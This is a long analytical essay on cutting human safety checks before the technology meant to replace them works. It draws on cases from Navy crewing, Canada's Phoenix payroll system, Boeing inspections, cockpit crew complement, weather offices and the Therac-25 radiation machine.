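Some cruisers already had a package of automation called Smart Ship, and others did not. Figures from Rodney and colleagues allow a comparison:

| Type of ship | Average enlisted crew, 2002 | Average enlisted crew, March 2009 | Reduction |
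|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with Smart Ship | 351 | 295 | 16% |
| Cruisers without Smart Ship | 358 | 294 | 18% |
| Destroyers, earlier version | 303 | 241 | 21% |
| Destroyers, later version | 323 | 248 | 23% |
| Frigates | 204 | 175 | 14% |

In 2002 the Navy calculated that a cruiser with the automation needed 20 fewer sailors than one without it. By 2009 both kinds had crews of nearly the same size. Either the automation saved almost no labour, or sailors on the cruisers without it were doing by hand the work that machines did on the others.

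In Armed Forces Journal's *Head count* (2011), George Galdorisi and Scott Truver wrote that the cuts relied on advanced technologies, "many of which were not funded or realized", but did not list the missing ones. They contrasted these ships with the new Zumwalt destroyer, whose planners started from a crew of zero, analysed more than 18,000 tasks and arrived at 148 people. That method is better but not foolproof, since GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) notes that crews on the Navy's new ship classes grew as it gained experience running them.

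The Navy certainly weakened its human checks, but the evidence supports at most a possible early removal. The lookouts' case looks more like removal at installation, because the trials tested better use of technology already on board. The technicians' case is closer to early removal, because planners were counting on equipment that had not arrived. However, planners were also counting on repair staff ashore, who are not a technical safeguard, and no public record matches particular posts to particular devices.

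The order of events is clearer in training, although instructors do not catch errors at sea. According to Navy Times' *Navy's massive training overhaul faces long term threat* (2018), the Navy cut spending on classroom instructors by 21%, then moved the money meant for improving training to other programmes. It never fully introduced the computer-based courses that were to replace the instructors.

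The effect of computer-based training on sailors' skills is disputed. Rodney and colleagues found no evidence that computer-based courses in Navy schools did harm, and in a one-off test, engineering students on a new, partly computer-based course remembered more than those on the old one. But leaders on 11 ships told GAO that sailors taught by computer needed more training on board. Senior sailors were supervising or finishing work that junior sailors used to do alone, and smaller crews had fewer people to teach the junior sailors.

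### What happened to the ships

Reports of broken equipment awaiting repair were stable from 1998 to 2006 and then rose sharply. On cruisers, destroyers and frigates, Rodney and colleagues found that the less serious reports rose as crews shrank, with a correlation of −0.87. But they had only nine observations, and the Navy was also cutting repair staff ashore during the same years.

Inspection results are harder to interpret. Inspectors judged a ship unfit for sustained combat in one of 59 inspections of cruisers and destroyers from 2003 to 2007, and in six of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO thought the numbers were too small to establish a trend. The increase is larger than chance would usually produce, though choosing where to split the years after seeing the results exaggerates it. Ships had also begun to borrow sailors from elsewhere to prepare for inspections, which may have hidden some of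 the decline. The number of serious accidents showed no clear trend.

A panel led by Phillip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, was more certain. *Lean Manning goes Salamander* (CDR Salamander, 2010), a blog post by a retired officer, reproduces a press account of the panel's findings. The share of ships that failed inspection rose from about 3.5% between 1994 and 1999 to almost 14% between 2005 and 2009. The panel blamed a series of connected decisions about crews, training and maintenance, so its findings do not isolate the effect of smaller crews.

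GAO found that the Navy spent less on personnel for most classes of ship after the cuts, but that higher maintenance costs offset the savings. Navy officials attributed the higher maintenance costs to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors. GAO wrote that its analysis did not separate the effect of smaller crews from the rest. GAO's blog post *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) said the experiment "backfired", but the data support only the weaker conclusion that the Navy cannot show it saved money overall. That still undermines the idea that savings from removing people will pay for the technology to replace them.

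The Navy also had an earlier warning. Admiral John Harvey, who commanded its Fleet Forces, described it to Congress in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fleet Readiness* (2010). In the late 1970s Harvey helped bring into service a frigate designed for a very small crew, with repair staff ashore to do much of the maintenance. When he took the list of jobs to the repair centre in Florida, the staff laughed and told him it was his problem. Hinkle and Glover wrote in their 2004 paper that the failure to deliver promised shore support was a major reason the Navy could not keep the frigates' crews small.

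### Canada's pay advisers

The Canadian government also cut staff before its replacement payroll system worked. Their work was an administrative check rather than a physical safety check, but payroll errors can leave people unable to pay the rent.

Pay advisers in each department used to enter changes such as promotions, overtime and parental leave, and correct mistakes. From 2012 the government moved this work for 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It eliminated about 1,200 advisers' posts and created about 550 jobs at the centre, about 460 of them for pay advisers. Few of the experienced advisers moved there. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year through the centre and Phoenix, new software that would automate much of the work.

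Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016, and paid about 290,000 people. According to the Auditor General's 2018 report on how the government built it, IBM, the contractor, estimated in 2012 that the software would cost far more than the approved budget. Rather than ask for more money, the officials in charge removed or postponed some functions and cut the time and staff for building the system. They also cancelled a trial in one department that could have revealed whether Phoenix was ready. At launch, Phoenix could not properly process retroactive pay, which employees are owed when a new wage agreement covers past months.

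The Auditor General reported in 2017 that outstanding underpayments and overpayments totalled more than C$520 million by that June. At the time, the government expected to spend about C$540 million over three years on repairs, equal to nearly eight years of the planned savings. The Auditor General expected the cost to be higher, and it later reached billions of dollars.

This case meets all four conditions for early removal. The advisers caught errors, the government eliminated most of their posts, Phoenix was not yet in service, and the expected savings depended partly on Phoenix and partly on centralising the work. The case is weaker evidence of how much harm the cuts caused, because the software created many of the errors. A full staff of experienced advisers would not have prevented those errors, but could have corrected them sooner.

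The government had to rebuild the staff it had cut. It opened temporary pay offices in several cities, asked former advisers to return, and by 2018 had more than doubled the number of people working on pay. These staff faced hundreds of thousands of unfinished requests, and new ones kept arriving. When human checks are restored after such a gap, staff have to deal with the errors that accumulated in the meantime as well as current ones.

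### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing carried out much less of its 2019 plan to cut thousands of inspections and about 900 inspectors' posts. It cited better tools as a reason, and some of them, such as the electronic ribbon on the 787, were already in use.

The machinists' union objected that Boeing was removing a second person's check on the work, and it disputed the defect data behind the plan. Boeing says it kept the inspector posts and reinstated any inspections it had dropped. In January 2024 it told staff that it had about 20% more inspectors than in 2019.

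That message followed an accident on 5 January, when a panel blew off a nearly new 737 over Oregon because workers had refitted it without its four bolts. The Federal Aviation Administration then audited the production line, found repeated failures to follow quality-control requirements, and limited how many 737s Boeing could build. It objected to Boeing's quality control as a whole, not to the 2019 plan. Workers had also failed to record that they had opened the panel, which would have prompted an inspection when they closed it, so more inspectors would have helped only if someone had known about the work.

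The 900 cuts never took place, so they do not count as early removal. Some of the inspections that Boeing dropped and later reinstated might, but the public record does not show which tool was meant to replace each one or what state that tool was in when the inspection was dropped. An inspection dropped when its tool was in use but unproven counts as removal at installation, and one replaced by mechanics checking their own work had no technical replacement.

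Boeing could reverse its decision fairly easily because it still employed inspectors. Restoring an inspection mainly meant changing the instructions for the job. But some of the inspectors may have been inexperienced, because Boeing lost many long-serving workers during the pandemic and had to train their successors.

### Why a check is slow to return

Before an organisation restores staff, it has to notice that something is wrong. When the Navy abolished a post, the sailor in it usually stayed until the next scheduled move, and then nobody took over. Rodney and colleagues calculated that the full effect did not reach ships until 2008, years after the main decisions. The Navy concluded in 2010 that smaller crews had harmed its ships. Harvey told Congress that each initiative had rested on assumptions, and that "the plan didn't change" when some of them failed.

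Restoring staff also requires people with the right skills. Navy technicians learn partly by working in repair shops ashore between postings at sea, and the Navy had cut those shops too. In 2010 Harvey wanted to rebuild them to produce experienced petty officers. That takes years, because recruits need training, and the experienced sailors who could train them were already covering for missing colleagues.

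Money is another obstacle, because an organisation that has spent the savings from a cut must take money from something else to reverse it. Balisle's panel recommended 6,524 additional posts on ships and ashore. But Harvey planned to restore crews by moving sailors within a total force of about 324,000, so many of those sent to ships would have to leave other work. At the same hearing, Congressman Randy Forbes complained that the Navy had taken money from staffing and maintenance to buy and modernise equipment.

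Cutting staff also changes how the remaining people work. Before the cuts, a destroyer could take on supplies from another ship at two stations at once. Afterwards, crews told GAO, they could operate only one, so the two ships had to sail dangerously close together for longer. Navy planners also still used a model based on a 70-hour week, which made overworked crews look large enough. In GAO's podcast *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), GAO director John Pendleton cited a 2014 Navy study that found sailors working about 90 hours a week, or 108 with training and administrative duties.

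The Navy revised its crewing assumptions in January 2019, after a new study of how sailors spend their time. According to GAO, the new calculation raised the required crew by 32 people, or about 10%, on a DDG 51 destroyer and by 23 on one class of amphibious ship. These increases came 17 years after the Navy lengthened the working week in its model.

Raising crew requirements does not by itself add sailors to ships. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reports that the average shortfall against required crews grew from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020, though some of that increase may reflect the higher requirements. Until shortly before the report, the Navy compared its crews only with funded posts, so it did not count required but unfunded posts as vacant.

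The delay may also have played a part in the 2017 collisions of two destroyers with merchant ships, which killed 17 sailors. The Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, told the Senate that the crew cuts of the early 2000s might be creating safety risks. But the ships were based in Japan, where crews had no dedicated training periods and 37% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews had expired. The crew cuts alone therefore cannot explain the collisions, and a fully restored crew might still have been badly trained.

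The factory manager who expects to rehire an inspector if the camera is late faces the same delays on a smaller scale. Suppose the manager waits six months past the camera's due date before giving up on it, then needs nine months to get the wages approved and to hire and train someone. By the time the new inspector starts, 15 months after the due date, seven or eight more cracked valves have reached customers than if the old inspector had stayed. If the camera is less than 15 months late, being able to rehire an inspector prevents none of that harm.

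## Requiring proof of equal safety first: cockpits and weather stations

Restoring a safety check can take years, so some regulators require proof of equal safety before they let anyone remove one. They have applied such rules to the number of pilots in a cockpit and to closing local weather offices.

### Who has to prove what

Under an equal-safety test, whoever wants to remove the person on duty must prove that doing so is at least as safe as the present arrangement, counting everything that person now does. If the evidence is inconclusive, the person stays, whereas the opposite rule would allow the removal unless someone showed that it would do harm.

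The choice of rule matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the valve inspector finds 30 of 50 cracked valves in a trial, and the new camera finds 33 of another 50. The camera looks better, but with so few valves its true detection rate could be up to 13 percentage points lower than the inspector's. On this evidence, the inspector would stay under an equal-safety test but be dismissed under the opposite rule.

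No trial can prove that two rates are identical, so a workable test also needs a margin, the largest shortfall the regulator will tolerate. With a margin of five percentage points, if the camera is exactly as good as the inspector, the factory would need to test each on about 1,500 cracked valves for a four-in-five chance of passing. If the camera stops 90% of cracks, about two dozen valves each would be enough. The test is therefore a serious obstacle to a replacement that is roughly as good as the person, but a small one to a replacement that is much better.

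The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applied both rules to small business jets. Certain Cessna Citations legally need two pilots, but in 1984 the FAA began to let some fly with one. When commenters worried about safety, the agency answered that no data specifically showed that one pilot was less safe, and that it expected the flights to produce useful data. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published in September, announced the end of these exemptions. Over the previous 18 years, the jets flying with one pilot under an exemption had crashed at about twice the rate of similar Citations designed for one pilot. The law allows an exemption only if it provides an equivalent level of safety or does not harm safety, and the agency decided that its data undermined the claim that these exemptions met that standard.

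The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The FAA calculated the accident rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, and compared one group of lone pilots with another, so nobody can tell how many of the accidents a second pilot would have prevented. Poor training may explain some of the difference. The agency had found falsified records and improper tests of pilots, and 13 of the 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider had lost their exemptions or been refused an extension. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two aviation groups asked the FAA to release its data. But under an equal-safety test the agency does not have to prove that one pilot is more dangerous, and it should have asked for more evidence in 1984.

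The FAA justified the Citation exemptions by citing flexibility and lower costs. No device had been promised as a replacement for the second pilot, so the exemptions did not remove a human check before its technical replacement worked.

### How airliners lost the flight engineer

Large airliners used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored and adjusted the engines, fuel and other systems. From 1948, US rules required one on any airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload assessment, under which a manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew was enough for safe operation. This is a looser standard than equal safety, because a crew of two may be safe enough and still be less safe than a crew of three.

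Two-pilot jets entered US airline service in the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they accounted for 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures. When the FAA approved another two-pilot jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, in August 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. The government averted a walkout by agreeing to an inquiry, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported in July 1981. President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the new jets that Boeing and Airbus were developing.

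McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, described automation at very different stages:

| Technology | Status in July 1981 |
|---|---|
| Simplified systems, with all controls within the two pilots' reach, on the DC-9 | In airline service since the mid-1960s |
| Digital flight guidance on the DC-9-80 | Certified in August 1980 and in service |
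| Electronic displays and more automated flight control on the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 | In development, with two-pilot certification planned for December 1982 to March 1983 |
| An airborne system to warn of collisions | Selected by the FAA in June 1981, with the first units expected in three to four years |

The DC-9-80's guidance system had two computers, either of which could run the whole system. The FAA counted ten changes from the previous model that reduced the pilots' work, nine of them by eliminating a task. Pilots from the FAA and the manufacturer also flew the aircraft on realistic airline routes for three days at a time, with equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated.

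ALPA argued that these trials should have used ordinary airline pilots as well as test pilots. It also argued that the manufacturer had counted physical tasks and ignored mental effort, and that a third crew member could watch for other aircraft. Many pilots complained that airlines may legally fly with some automatic equipment out of order, including equipment that had helped to justify the smaller crew. McLucas and colleagues acknowledged that the workload measurements had shortcomings, but found that no better method was generally accepted. The lack of an accepted alternative is a fair defence of the FAA's conduct, though the measurements may still have been poor.

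The accident record was stronger evidence. From 1971 to 1980, US passenger jets with two-person crews had 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures, and those with three-person crews had 1.73. The published rates imply about 23 such accidents for two-person crews and 51 for three-person crews. With numbers that small, the true two-person rate could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to almost 40% above it. Two-person crews had more accidents per million flight hours (1.58 against 0.96), but their flights were about half as long, and most accidents happen near takeoff or landing.

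Other evidence favoured a third person. In voluntary reports to a confidential safety system, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported near collisions they had noticed in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally useful lookouts. But nobody knows how often a pilot would have seen the aircraft a moment later, and three-person crews reported more near collisions per departure than two-person crews.

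The task force concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that a third was not justified on safety grounds. It reasoned that two-person crews, with more than 19 million departures, had a safety record statistically indistinguishable from that of three-person crews, and were therefore at least as safe. This doesn't strictly follow, because a difference of 20% or 30% could have gone undetected. But the record did rule out a large loss of safety, which no one can do for one-person freight trains.

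The task force concluded only that two people could "potentially" fly the Boeing and Airbus jets safely. The aircraft had not yet been through their flight tests, so the task force left the decision to certification. The removal of the flight engineer therefore mostly followed proof of safety. The collision-warning system, a promised safeguard, came late, since US rules did not require it on large airliners until the end of 1993. However, the task force did not rely on the system, because it thought a third crew member added too little protection against collisions to matter, with or without it.

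Airlines have since retired nearly all their three-person jets, and fatal accidents have become much rarer per flight. This makes it unlikely that flight engineers were preventing a large share of accidents that two pilots could not. It doesn't show that flight engineers were useless, because better engines, training and warning systems also made flying safer. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, ALPA now says it accepted the two-pilot cockpit only after rigorous testing had proved it safe.

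### Flying with one pilot while the other sleeps

Manufacturers now want to go further and let one pilot leave the controls to sleep during the cruise phase of a long flight, while the other flies alone with the autopilot on. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. Current EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial passenger jet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out to write rules for flying with one pilot during cruise, provided it is at least as safe as today's operations.

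EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to find out whether one pilot could meet that condition. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) was published in June 2025 with the answer. The team listed what two pilots do in each kind of situation, such as a fire, a fuel leak or bad weather, and asked what would change if one of them were asleep. It drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two flight simulator experiments. A period alone at the controls lasted up to 150 minutes, including the time for the other pilot to wake up and hear what had happened.

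**Incapacitation.** In an older experiment, a pilot pretended to become subtly unwell, and the colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. The researchers set this as the standard for any replacement, and found no instrument that could detect the full range of problems a colleague can. Eye-tracking cameras may miss drowsiness behind sunglasses. Software that looks for unusual control inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but that interval is ten times the colleague's average delay, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

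**Fatigue.** In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while only one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A sleeping pilot is also a poor backup at first, because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act.

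When a passenger fell ill in a simulated flight, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The researchers found that software might cross-check some predictable tasks, but that current technology could not cross-check every decision.

They also noted that a healthy pilot goes to the toilet about every two hours, which would leave nobody at the controls.

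Some results were encouraging. Lone pilots rated their workload during cruise as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But in that test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had promised systems to monitor the pilot and help the crew hand over, but had given the researchers too few details to estimate how well these would work. The systems may be excellent, but they can't count toward proof of equal safety until people outside the companies can assess them, which the companies can make possible by sharing their data.

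EASA accepted the conclusion and asked for a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and deal with security threats. The new technology first has to show a benefit in aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls. This is a good way to test individual components. For example, researchers can run an alertness monitor alongside a second pilot for years and compare which notices problems first. Flights with two pilots can't show how pilots behave when they are alone for two hours, so answering that question would eventually still require simulators or a cautious trial.

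### The manufacturers and the pilots

The manufacturers argue that existing cockpits are already so automated that one pilot can manage long stretches of cruise. They can also point out that one pilot already flies alone during the other's toilet breaks and during the in-seat naps of up to 45 minutes that European guidance allows. Scheduled sleep might leave both pilots fresher for landing, although the researchers could not establish this. The plan was meant to let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights, but the researchers expected little saving unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators would.

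The pilots' best evidence is about incapacitation. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident data from the 1980s. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 cases of an incapacitated pilot, and another pilot landed the aircraft safely each time. Charter and similar operators recorded 32 cases, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the danger of the present proposal, which keeps a second pilot on board, but it shows why two pilots are so much safer than one. When airlines dropped the flight engineer, they kept two pilots who could take over from each other in case of illness and check each other's work, and leaving one pilot alone at the controls removes both protections.

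In its case against single-pilot operations, ALPA also argues that two pilots sitting side by side coordinate through nods and gestures, and that one can quickly take over from the other. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), describes smaller crews as cost-cutting sold as innovation and demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight.

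Some of the pilots' leaders seem to reject smaller cockpit crews whatever the evidence, so proof of equal safety may not persuade them. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) quotes ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, hoping that better technology will not "replace pilots or allow operators to reduce crew complement". ALPA was more flexible in 1981, when it conceded that airliners might one day no longer need a third crew member.

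EASA had planned to decide in 2027, but in January 2025 it postponed the decision to 2030. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that in September 2026 the agency was preparing requirements for AI in cockpits and watching demonstrations in Cologne. Airliners in Europe still need two pilots at the controls.

### Closing a weather office

In the 1990s the US National Weather Service replaced more than 250 local offices with about 120 larger ones. New radars had a longer range, and automated stations could record temperature, wind and cloud without an observer. Communities worried that they would lose the person who knew the local weather before the equipment was shown to work, and Congress wrote an equal-safety test into the *Weather Service Modernization Act* (1992).

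The Act defined "automate" as replacing employees with automated weather equipment. Before the agency could close, merge, automate or move an office under its modernisation plan, the Secretary of Commerce had to certify that weather services in the area would be no worse than those it already received. The evidence had to include a description of the local weather, a detailed comparison of services before and after, and results from the new equipment in operation. The Secretary also had to identify any area that the new radars could not cover at 10,000 feet. The National Weather Service (1996) had to correct this figure in its draft criteria for closing offices.

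A certification passed through several hands:

1. The National Research Council, an independent scientific body, reviewed the criteria. According to the National Weather Service (1994), it endorsed them but had reservations about some that concerned the automated stations.
2. The meteorologist responsible for the office compared the old and new services and recommended certification.
3. The agency published the proposal, and the public had 60 days to comment.
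4. The Secretary made the final decision.

The National Weather Service had to switch on new equipment before it could drop the old arrangement. Its *Weather Service Modernization Criteria* (1996) added special criteria for automating an office, which could happen only after the office's automated station was in service. In Indianapolis, the official who recommended merging two offices noted that the airport's automated station was already working and that the old radar had been retired. The recommendation, printed in the Federal Register (1996), was based on the official's "professional judgement" after reviewing the documents. This was a weakness because the official worked for the agency that wanted the change, though outside review of the criteria and public comment partly offset it.

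In 2025 the Weather Service lost more than 500 employees through dismissals, early retirement and resignation offers. Some offices stopped operating overnight, and others launched fewer weather balloons. Later that year the agency got permission to hire several hundred people.

As worded, the 1992 law did little to prevent these cuts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires certification for closing, merging, automating or moving an office under the modernisation plan, but not for some other changes. The Act classes a significant change in staffing as a change in operations, not as automation. The Code of Federal Regulations also has a category for a temporary "unplanned decrease in staff", which covers retirements and resignations. That category fits the events of 2025 badly, because the government had encouraged people to leave and many posts stayed empty for months. But the offices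 were still open, and no machine had formally replaced anyone.

So the law required proof of equal safety when equipment was going to replace a meteorologist, but not when a meteorologist's job was cut without a replacement. The cuts also don't count as early removal, because the government presented them as part of shrinking its workforce, not as a switch to new technology. If an equal-safety test covers only closure or automation, an organisation can still weaken a check by cutting staff.

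### What such tests cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. EASA's research began in 2021, and its decision is not due until 2030. A slow test could lead to deaths that a promised technology would have prevented, but only if it delays the technology itself and not just the removal of the person. EASA wants the smart cockpit in two-pilot aircraft first, so passengers could benefit from it while the agency gathers evidence. The airlines' loss in the meantime is mostly financial.

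A test can also preserve an arrangement after the reason for it has gone. The 80,000-pound rule, which lasted 17 years, required a flight engineer because of an aircraft's weight, regardless of what the crew had to do. Choosing the baseline is also hard. Suppose the smart cockpit prevents a third of accidents. One pilot in a smart cockpit might be as safe as two pilots in today's, and would pass EASA's test, but two pilots in a smart cockpit would be safer still. With today's operations as the baseline, airlines could use up the whole safety gain by removing a pilot. If the baseline rises with each improvement, a lone pilot may never pass, because a second pilot nearly always adds some safety. Large US railways face this problem of a rising baseline under the "as safe or safer" rule for train crews.

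The human performance used as a baseline can also get worse. A weather office that has lost a third of its staff is too easy to match, as is an overworked valve inspector, so a fair test compares the replacement with the office at its normal staffing.

It is hard to test whether a change makes rare disasters more common. Suppose two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every five million flights. Flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise would have to complete about 15 million trips without a fatal accident before anyone could conclude from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that their accident rate was no higher. At 1,000 flights a day, that would take about 41 years.

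A regulator that insisted on such statistics in 1965 would have kept the flight engineer for decades. The two-pilot jets passed a looser test, and only then accumulated the 19 million departures that reassured the task force. This is a good argument for allowing some changes before there is full proof. The Citation exemptions are a reason for caution. The FAA expected those flights to provide data too, but it didn't begin its in-depth review of whether trainers were following the conditions until 2024, 40 years after the first exemption.

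Arbitrators reached a sensible compromise on crew size for United Airlines' first Boeing 737s. After a long evaluation, they accepted that two people should eventually be able to fly the aircraft, but found that a third would make it safer while it was new. The compromise had no firm end date, and United flew its 737s with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. That was 13 years after the first one arrived.

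## Medical devices: safeguards removed, postponed and tested

United Airlines kept a third person in the cockpit of its 737s while the aircraft was new. In the early 1980s, by contrast, a Canadian manufacturer built a radiation machine without the protective hardware that had worked on an earlier model, and relied on a new program to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

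### The Therac-25

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons to destroy a tumour. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam and the electrons treat the patient directly. For deeper ones, the machine fires a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that converts it into X-rays, and a filter then evens out and weakens the radiation. If the strong beam comes on without the target and filter in its path, the patient receives an enormous dose.

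On the Therac-25 this equipment sat on a rotating turntable, which had to be in the right position for the machine to be safe. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but mainly for convenience. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks, devices that block an action until conditions are safe, guarded against unsafe operation in the rest of the machine. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), moved many of these safety functions to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware.

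One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from earlier models. AECL's quality manager told hospitals that it had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

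The best-understood fault caused two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons.
2. The program began to set the beam for X-rays, which included adjusting magnets for about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
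4. The program checked for changes only at the start of the magnet adjustment, so it missed the correction and left the beam set for X-rays.
5. Another part of the program did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. Nothing compared the two settings. The screen showed that the machine was ready, and the operator turned on the beam.

The overdose overwhelmed the instruments that measured radiation, so the screen showed a large underdose. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Pauses were common and had always been harmless, so in the March accident the operator pressed the key to proceed. The beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get off the table. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500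 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with the 180 rads his doctors had prescribed.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At a training centre in Chicago, a physicist noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, because beginners edited the prescription in unusual ways. The protective circuits stopped the beam each time. This is strong evidence that the old circuits would have saved the two people the error killed in Texas.

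A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter rolled over from 255 to zero, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. Correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented this overdose, but a hardware cut-off independent of the program could have.

| Date | Place | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
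| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Died of cancer that November, but would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Needed surgery and skin grafts, and had lasting scars and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Lost the use of an arm and both legs, and died of the overdose after five months |
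| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Already terminally ill, died in April of complications related to the overdose |

### What AECL told the hospitals

After the first accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

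That claimed improvement was part of the reason a hospital physicist in Yakima did not suspect the machine when a patient developed a strange striped burn a few months later. AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. In March 1986 it gave the centre in Tyler much the same answer and suggested an electrical problem. Outside engineers found no such problem. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April, and the second Tyler overdose happened four days later.

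Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to reproduce the fault, which took practice because it occurred only when they typed quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them that typing speed mattered.

A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a separate sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked for one that November. AECL agreed to fit one only after the last overdose, along with a circuit to cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, advice that stood until August.

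The closest category for the Therac-25 is removal at installation, but it fits only loosely because AECL left the hardware safeguard out of a new model instead of taking it off machines in use. It was not a case of early removal, since the safeguard was technical and the software that replaced it was in service, though inadequately tested. A human check did weaken, however. One operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

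The case also shows that a long run without serious accidents does not prove a replacement is safe. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, because the fault appeared only when someone made a particular correction quickly. A valve factory could likewise use a camera for two years without apparent problems and still not know that it misses a rare crack.

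Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause, and also fault AECL for failing to follow up on complaints and for its unrealistic risk estimates. It is unclear why the company trusted the software so much. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL managed the work.

### Watching devices after they go on sale

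When the Therac-25 injured its first patient, US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. The FDA still considers the reports it receives incomplete and often late, according to GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024).

In 2012 Congress required the FDA to adopt active surveillance, which meant searching health records and insurance claims for signs that a device was harming people, without waiting for somebody to report it. The FDA set out its plan in 2013 and hoped to spot possible problems in near real time. Citeline's *Planning Board Proposes Postmarket Device Surveillance Timeline* describes a proposal from outside advisers to get a national system running in seven years.

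By early 2024 the FDA had funded a coordinating centre, NESTcc, which had recruited 19 organisations to a research network and built a computing system that could analyse patients' data without moving it. But the FDA was not yet using the system to monitor any device. It planned to start by December 2024 with two devices, the duodenoscope (a tube for viewing the small intestine), which had a known problem with infections, and robotic equipment for removing gallbladders. Monitoring them required data from at least two partners, covering 10 million patients, but by April NESTcc had signed up one partner.

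In the month of the deadline, NESTcc's *Active Surveillance Update* (2024) still described monitoring of the two devices as a plan, and NESTcc's updates page has no later entry. More than 12 years after the law, about as long as the railways took to finish positive train control, there was no public evidence that the promised system was monitoring any device.

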